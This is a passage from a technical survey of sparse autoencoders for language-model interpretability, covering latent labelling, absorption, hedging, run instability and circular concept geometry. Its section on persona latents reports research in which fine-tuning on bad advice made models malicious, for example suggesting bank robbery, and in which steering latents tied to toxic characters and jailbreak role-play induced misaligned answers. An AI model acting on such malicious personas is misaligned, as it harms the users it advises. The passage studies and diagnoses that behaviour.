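Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 latents of the small model SmolLM2 by showing GPT-5-mini the 16 passages that activated each latent most strongly. Their prompt marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets, and in several labels GPT-5-mini described these brackets as if they were part of the original text. Errors like this are a reason to read a sample of labels before trusting the rest.

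The passages that activate a latent most strongly can also make it look narrower than it is, since weaker activations may cover a broader concept. Adding passages on which the latent is inactive helps the labelling model identify what distinguishes the passages that activate it. Labelling some latents requires long passages, because they respond to a tone or a kind of character that can't be identified from a single token.

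The test in steps 3 and 4 catches labels that are too vague or wrong, but the score also depends on which models write and test the labels. For the 100 most important latents in one of Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Pythia-1.4B, the average AUROC was 0.55 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.67 when the models swapped roles. As with a probe, a good score doesn't show how the latent affects the output.

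Labels alone don't show which latents matter for a question. Researchers can narrow the search by comparing each latent's average value on two sets of texts, or by looking at which latents are active when the model fails. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen team ranked the latents active on the answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing that latent removed the Chinese.

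### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the concept is unknown, meaning that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why results with sparse autoencoders have been mixed. On 113 tasks with known concepts, classifiers trained on latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In another comparison, with 500 known concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both controlled a model's output better than latents did. Peng and colleagues point out that latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. The 113-task study also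 found no advantage for latents when examples were scarce, where a more convenient format could have helped.

Their main example of success is generating hypotheses. Given headlines and the number of clicks each received, the method trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and labels them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva also led that study, so the evidence is not independent of the argument.

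In a second example, researchers at Anthropic studied how a model writes rhymes. At the end of a line that finished with "grab it", they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that later ended the next line. The model had apparently planned the rhyme before starting that next line, and intervention experiments supported this. The researchers could not have known beforehand which word to build a probe for.

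Imperfect latents are also more useful for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis. Researchers can then test the hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent. This test can't show whether the dictionary lacks a latent that would have suggested a better hypothesis.

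Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider known concepts more important, since steering a model usually starts with a known concept. They also don't rule out that sparse autoencoders will become competitive for known concepts.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The most detailed example of finding an unknown concept with a sparse autoencoder comes from OpenAI. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad data from a narrow domain, such as incorrect advice on car maintenance, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank. "Bad car advice" describes the training data but does not explain the wider change, so it was unclear which concept to train a probe to detect.

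Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for it in four steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of its original training text.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average value rose across nine misaligned models. They kept the top 1,000.
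3. They steered the original model with each of these latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest latent, which had ranked tenth in step 2, responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Steering against these latents made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original training text teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, so the model also takes on the rest of their behaviour.

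The change in this "toxic persona" latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this result is less impressive because the latent had been selected using nine of the misaligned models. Tests with mixed training data are more convincing. The latent's activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

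Wang and colleagues already knew the behaviour and could grade it with another model, so the method discovered only its cause. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But identifying them as causes would have required a way to measure the harm. The fine-tuning was also brief, which made it easier to use the same autoencoder on the model before and after.

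In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Fine-tuning again strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

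## How sparse autoencoders split, merge and miss concepts

Many latents match their labels less well than they seem to, because they cover only part of a concept or mix in a related one. Some concepts have no latent. Most of these faults follow from what the training objective rewards, so more training does not remove them.

The derivations below use law and contract law again. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one for the parent (law) and the child (contract law). Each concept has strength 1 when it is present, and 20% of the texts about law are about contract law. The activation is p for 80% of the texts about law and p + c for the other 20%.

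### Splitting

A narrow dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a wider one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. The training objective favours this split because each specific latent can point in the direction of the typical activation for its topic. A single active algebra latent therefore reconstructs a text about algebra better than the general latent would.

*A is for Absorption* found that one of Google's public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B split the concept "starts with L" into two latents, one for lower-case and one for capital letters. This does little harm if someone finds both latents, but a person who finds only one will think the autoencoder misses half the cases.

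A k-sparse probe trained on latents can find the latents that a concept has split into. *A is for Absorption* counts a concept as split if adding a latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, every additional latent added less than 0.01. The latents for a split concept can be used together as one detector, but finding them takes labelled examples, so this works only for concepts that someone has already named.

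### Absorption

In absorption, the dictionary still has a latent for the general concept, but that latent does not activate on some texts where the concept is present. On those texts, a more specific latent supplies the general latent's part of the activation. Training for sparsity causes this, as a comparison of two dictionaries for the law texts shows.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
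| Directions | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Values when the activation is p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values when the activation is p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 cost | 1.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption is sparser by either measure. The encoder can easily produce these values. If the law latent's encoder row is p − c, the latent's value is 1 on the activation p and 0 on p + c.

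Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the second direction is proportional to c + δp and the first encoder row is p − δc. The average L1 cost is then

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This falls steadily as δ grows from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (absorption), so gradient descent can reach absorption without crossing a barrier. TopK autoencoders also benefit from absorption, because it frees one of their k active latents to reconstruct something else. *A is for Absorption* confirmed this in a toy experiment with BatchTopK.

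The "law" latent now doesn't activate on any text about contract law, which is a fifth of the texts it should activate on. To find this fault, an inspector has to collect texts about law without using the latent and count how many fail to activate it. Reading the passages that do activate it would not reveal the fault, since all of them are about law.

*A is for Absorption* compared autoencoder latents with linear probes on a spelling task, where the right answer is always known. The prompts gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of one more word. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the word's activation and picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. In every public autoencoder tested, whether it had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, these latents had a lower average F1 score than the probes.

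One latent for S, at layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for variants of that word instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's answer far more than doing the same to any other latent. It had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the latent's direction. The model therefore got the first letter of "short" from a latent that appeared to be about one word.

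To measure how common absorption is, the paper counts words for which the probe detects the letter, none of the letter's own latents activate, and one other latent that overlaps with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including some trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders.

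The true rate is probably higher still, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. In a toy experiment where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent stayed active when the child was present, but its value dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

The count also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter to the position of the answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, instead measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, without removing any latents. This measure works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed component.

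### Hedging

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but narrower ones can mix concepts together. If a dictionary is too small to include a contract law latent, the law latent takes on part of the contract direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the reconstruction error.

Suppose a single latent has to reconstruct all the law texts. Its direction is tilted from p towards c by an angle θ, and its value is the activation's projection onto that direction. The average squared error is

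0.8 sin²θ + 0.2 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly at p has an error of 0.20. The error is lowest, at 0.153, when the latent tilts about 13 degrees toward c, so that its direction contains about a quarter as much of c as of p. Chanin and colleagues found roughly the same ratio when they trained a one-latent autoencoder on data in which the child appeared in 20% of the parent's cases. A stronger L1 penalty did not correct the tilt, because contract law never appears without law, so the tilted latent is active on the same texts as a correct one.

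Hedging also occurs between features that are correlated but not nested. When the two features were positively correlated, hedging occurred with a weak L1 penalty but not with a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, regardless of the penalty's strength. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly despite the correlation.

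| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the objective | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| The second concept | has its own latent | has no latent |
| Relation between the concepts | nested, or nearly so | any correlation |
| Encoder row of the first latent | subtracts the second concept | adds part of it |
| Direction of the first latent | stays correct | tilts |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |

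A hedged latent looks right but noisy, because it also responds a little to a related concept, and steering with it changes both concepts. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents were hedged, their directions should shift along those of the new latents as the new latents take over the related concepts. They measured the size of this shift and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. The result was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

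In one case, researchers added a single latent, which learned to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Widening the dictionary reduces such mixing but increases absorption.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even a sparse autoencoder with a latent for every feature merges features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent also contained parts of other features, with a positive sign for features that tend to occur with its own and a negative sign for features that tend not to. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain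 a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were correct.

An autoencoder that makes this mistake can have a lower reconstruction error than a correct one. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers often rank autoencoders by reconstruction error at equal L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, an autoencoder that started with the correct directions moved away from them when trained at an L0 of 1.8.

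The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Latents that contain pieces of the same features have more similar directions, so the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions should be lowest near the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on the latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. Most public autoencoders, including those in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, have an L0 below this.

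However, an L0 of 200 is not best for every purpose. In *A is for Absorption*, single latents detected first letters best at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer, and the best value also varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that one setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others. At some layers the average cosine is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the test is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one.

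The test requires training several autoencoders, and a higher L0 leaves more active latents to interpret on every token. Starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. In the example with 50 features, an autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 still learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Matryoshka training and its side effect

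Matryoshka training counteracts absorption by making the first latents reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Suppose the smallest group contains only the law latent. If absorption stops that latent from firing on contract law, the group reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Averaged over all law texts, this adds 0.2 to the loss, which outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the sparsity penalty is large.

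*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrated the effect on synthetic data with nested features, where a standard autoencoder absorbed the parent feature and a Matryoshka one did not. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption and splitting than other designs in SAEBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B, and reconstructed activations about as well. They take more computation because every group of latents needs its own reconstruction, and another training run may not find the same latents.

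They also hedge more, because each early group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder. By the calculation above, a law latent that has to reconstruct the texts by itself tilts 13 degrees towards contract law. *HiPACE* (2026) raises a related problem in its theoretical argument for Matryoshka training. The average activation contains the children's directions as well as the parent's, so concluding that the first latent will align with the parent requires an extra assumption.

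Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five groups and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than standard training and ordinary Matryoshka training on measures of splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. The last of these tests whether removing a concept's latents damages only that concept's probe.

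The last of these results is weak evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores for targeted probe perturbation can fall during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better, and advises against using the metric. Also, no single set of weights can suit every family of concepts, because the balance depends on how often each child concept appears.

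### When the optimum itself is wrong

These examples have a few features with known correlations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask more generally when an autoencoder can recover all the true features from activations that mix them. They derive a closed-form solution for the autoencoder and show that it generally fails, with some features shrinking and others vanishing. But under extreme sparsity, the optimal solution is unique and recovers every feature.

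Sparsity matters because features are easier to recover when few are active at once. If only one is ever active at a time, every activation lies along a single feature's direction, so the directions are visible in the data. When several are active together, most activations are sums of feature directions, and a dictionary can lower its error by representing common sums instead of their parts.

The failure occurs at the objective's optimum, so neither more data nor better optimisation would remove it. But the result applies only to this objective and doesn't rule out recovering the features by another method. Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error so that it reflects the underlying features more than the mixed activations. In their experiments, this made latents respond more consistently to single concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a theoretical rule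 for choosing the weights, but in a language model nobody can compare the result with the true features.

### Disagreement between training runs

If an autoencoder found the model's own features, two runs with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, making the pairs as similar as possible each time. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

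Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK ones, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Absorption should decrease as k rises, so the lower overlap at higher k suggests that absorption is not the main cause of the mismatch.

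A latent can have a clear label in one run and no close match in another. One of the Pythia latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted the latent's activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

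In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to study which latents fail to reappear across runs. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

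| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective dimensions, as a share of the activation's | 80–81% | 59–65% |

Unstable latents mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

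The unstable directions from different runs spanned largely the same space, although the individual directions did not reappear. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one run also accounted for most of the variation among those in other runs. This can happen when many sets of directions describe the same space equally well, just as any two perpendicular lines can serve as the axes of a plane. A concept that follows a curve, such as the days of the week, can cause this. But the shared space has about 60% of all the dimensions, so finding it again reveals little about any single concept.

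Researchers can make a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents of several runs, removing duplicates, keeping those that reappear most often and briefly training the result. In GPT-2, such a dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, but making it requires several training runs instead of one. Someone who relies on a single latent can use less compute by training just one more autoencoder and checking whether the latent appears there too.

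### The case for larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, offers a more hopeful explanation of these failures. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features from one large, fixed set. If these features also occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents.

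A real autoencoder has far fewer latents than there are features to learn. The theory predicts that it will still recover the most common features if its L0 is right. For a dictionary of m latents, this guarantee covers any feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Rarer features may get no latent of their own. A larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones, and a large enough dictionary should contain both parent and child features.

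The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.

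Larger dictionaries separated some merged concepts. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. With 131,072 latents, the films and the electrical devices had separate latents. For nested sets of letter prefixes, places and species, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best on average at detecting both parent and child concepts.

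The latent for "starts with a" is an example of a parent latent that disappears and returns. The table gives the percentage of inputs that activated it for each two-letter beginning.

| Latents | L0 | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The theory explains this by the number of latents a family of concepts receives. For example, if pets, dogs and cats share a single latent, it will point mostly in the direction for pets and activate for all of them. With two latents, the solution with the lowest loss is one for pet-and-dog and another for pet-and-cat, which leaves none for pets in general. With three, pets, dogs and cats can each have their own latent.

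But the number of latents is not the whole explanation, because L0 also rose from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the higher L0, the parent no longer disappeared. A low L0 therefore probably caused the loss of "starts with a", which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Enlarging a dictionary without raising its L0 may still increase absorption.

The prediction about parents and children also depends on their relative strengths. In the derivation of absorption, the law latent's value on a text about contracts is the strength of law minus the strength of contract law, 1 − 1 = 0. If contract law were stronger, this value would have to be negative. The autoencoder does not allow negative values, so absorption would make the reconstruction inaccurate. The theory assumes that children are sometimes stronger than their parents. If they never are, absorption still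 gives a perfect reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty.

The theory predicts stability only for common features, so the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found does not refute it. The new results come from embedding models, and the researchers leave tests on the residual stream to future work, so the results do not show that a language model's latents are equally stable. Even in the embedding models, about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries were missing from at least one larger dictionary.

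## Concepts that do not lie along one direction

Some concepts do not lie along a single direction, unlike those in the examples of splitting, absorption and hedging. Weekdays repeat in a cycle, colours vary in both hue and lightness, and ages and temperatures run along a scale. In several language models, the activations for such values lie on circles, curves or curved surfaces.

### Why the values form circles and curves

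Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur together. For two months, this depends mainly on the gap between them, so January appears near December about as often as June appears near May. They prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics give month number m the coordinates

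a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink, so the first pair dominates and the months form a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve with smaller ripples. The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. The proof covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes closely match the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as the symmetry that arranges musical chords in a circle of fifths.

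### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate nearly determines the other. To find such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles, and all three ranked in the top 28 on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

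One test of whether models use the circles is to give them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it also has circles, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

They then changed the day inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

1. Reduce the activations on the day's token to their five main dimensions.
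2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the day's position on a circle, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the day's number.
3. Move the activation to another day's position and replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average.

In early layers, intervening on a plane in activation space shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane found by grouping latents worked nearly as well as the one fitted with labels. Moving the activation to other points in the plane showed that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

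These results show that the circle encodes the day, but not that the model calculates by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. They copied part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model usually answered "February". The addition happens around layer 18, but a circle doesn't appear at the answer position until about layer 22.

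### Seven points or a continuous ring

A circle drawn through the averages for the seven days also contains points between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane shifted it by one to two hours.

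When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved from one day straight towards the centre of the ring instead of around it, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, activations for the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

A separate latent for each weekday may therefore describe the model well, even though it seems to split a circle into pieces. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts with continuous values, such as colour.

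### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each active concept:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

A manifold here is a curve, such as a circle, or a surface. In a sentence about a hot Tuesday, m₁ might be a point on the weekday circle and m₂ a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy the model exactly. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because the mathematical definition requires a smoothness that real activations may not have.

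A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but lies in a two-dimensional plane. The second number determines how many latents are needed to span it. A sparse autoencoder can represent such a concept in several ways:

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents used for the concept | about as many as its dimensions | many | many |
| Active for any one value | the whole group | one or a few | several, partly shared with other values |
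| What one latent shows | one coordinate | one region | an overlapping piece, hard to interpret alone |

Bhalla and colleagues call both shattering and dilution "tiling", because in both cases latents cover regions of the manifold. In shattering, the simplest form, moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on.

### When a few latents are enough

Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that a concept lies in k dimensions and that k of the dictionary's directions span exactly that space. Suppose also that the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is at most μ, with

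μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the dictionary reconstructs the concept with error at most λ, an idealised sparse decoder can reconstruct it from those k latents alone, with error at most a constant times λ. For a two-dimensional concept, μ must be below 1/3, so the directions must be at least about 71 degrees apart. For a three-dimensional concept, μ must be below 1/5.

The theorem assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them. The idealised decoder can also use negative values, which ordinary latents can't take. Two non-negative latents reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering a whole circle centred on the origin takes at least three. But among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which violates the theorem's condition. An ordinary autoencoder can therefore meet the theorem's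 requirements only if the circle lies to one side of the origin.

Training can also favour extra directions, because one latent that points straight at an activation incurs a lower L1 penalty than several that add up to it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a concept fills a sphere evenly and the L1 penalty is small enough, adding a direction to a set that already spans the space lowers the best achievable loss.

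The proof does not cover TopK, but a tight limit on active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent may be active for a circle, N evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to sin(180°/N) times the radius. The maximum error is 43% of the radius with seven latents, and reducing it to 5% requires 63 latents. But if the data consist of only seven points on the circle, seven latents can reconstruct them perfectly with one active at a time.

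### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK autoencoders on data with known manifolds. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together points from four of the shapes. Each autoencoder had 512 latents, and the number that could be active at once was set between 3 and 25. When few latents could be active, unrelated shapes shared latents. When many could be active, redundant latents covered each shape. Small groups of latents came closest to spanning single shapes when the limit was between these extremes.

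The best reported capture was at about four active latents. This is surprising because four shapes of two or three dimensions each should need roughly 8 to 12 latents, and the groups were easiest to separate by co-activation at about 8 to 16. Together, the 48 shapes need about as many dimensions as the space has, so they were probably much less crowded than the features in a language model.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They varied one value in a template, as in "They are 40 years old", and chose latents one at a time to reconstruct the resulting variation in the activations. On average across concepts and autoencoders, the reconstruction kept improving well after they had chosen more latents than the concept has dimensions. They conclude that current autoencoders mostly dilute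 such concepts.

Many latents still responded to recognisable regions. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Among those for weekdays, different latents dominated near different days.

### Grouping latents by co-activation

Finding the latents for one concept by comparing their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail. Latents that capture a plane may be at right angles, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active on a token and to −1 otherwise, then fit

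p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other once the rest are known, so it excludes associations that arise only through a third latent. Capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones and dilution gives a mixture. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. The last step checks whether each group's values vary in only a few dimensions.

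Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity did not. This was a small test on hand-picked latents, but the full procedure also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. Another group tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was, a concept the researchers had not looked for.

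They call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Correlated concepts are also a problem. If December and Christmas directly predict each other in the text, their latents will have a positive coupling even though they represent different concepts. A dictionary of 32,768 latents also has about 537 million pairs, so starting with latents that respond to a known concept is usually easier.

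### Working with a tiled concept

Someone who suspects that a concept is tiled can check in four steps:

1. Write sentences that differ only in the concept's value, covering the whole range and using several templates.
2. Average the activations for each value and count how many principal components describe the differences.
3. Plot each latent's average value against the concept's value. Separate or repeating bumps are a sign of tiling.
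4. Add latents one at a time and see how many it takes to reconstruct the differences. A number far above the count from step 2 suggests tiling.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text mentions Wednesday, one latent may be enough. If the values are known and the task is to read or change which one is present, fitting a subspace is usually better. The circular probe described above works for cycles. For other scales, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reduces activations to 64 dimensions, averages them for each value and draws a smooth curve through the averages. Distributed alignment search can also find a subspace. Feucht and colleagues used it for weekdays and months, and their best subspaces had eight dimensions, so limiting the search to the two dimensions of a circle could miss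 information the model uses.

Increasing a single latent can move the activation off the manifold. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 10 and the activation is at Monday. Adding 10 units along Tuesday's direction moves it halfway to Tuesday in angle, but 18 units from the centre, where no day lies. Reaching Tuesday also requires removing Monday's contribution. A straight path between distant days passes too close to the centre. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 2.2 units from it.

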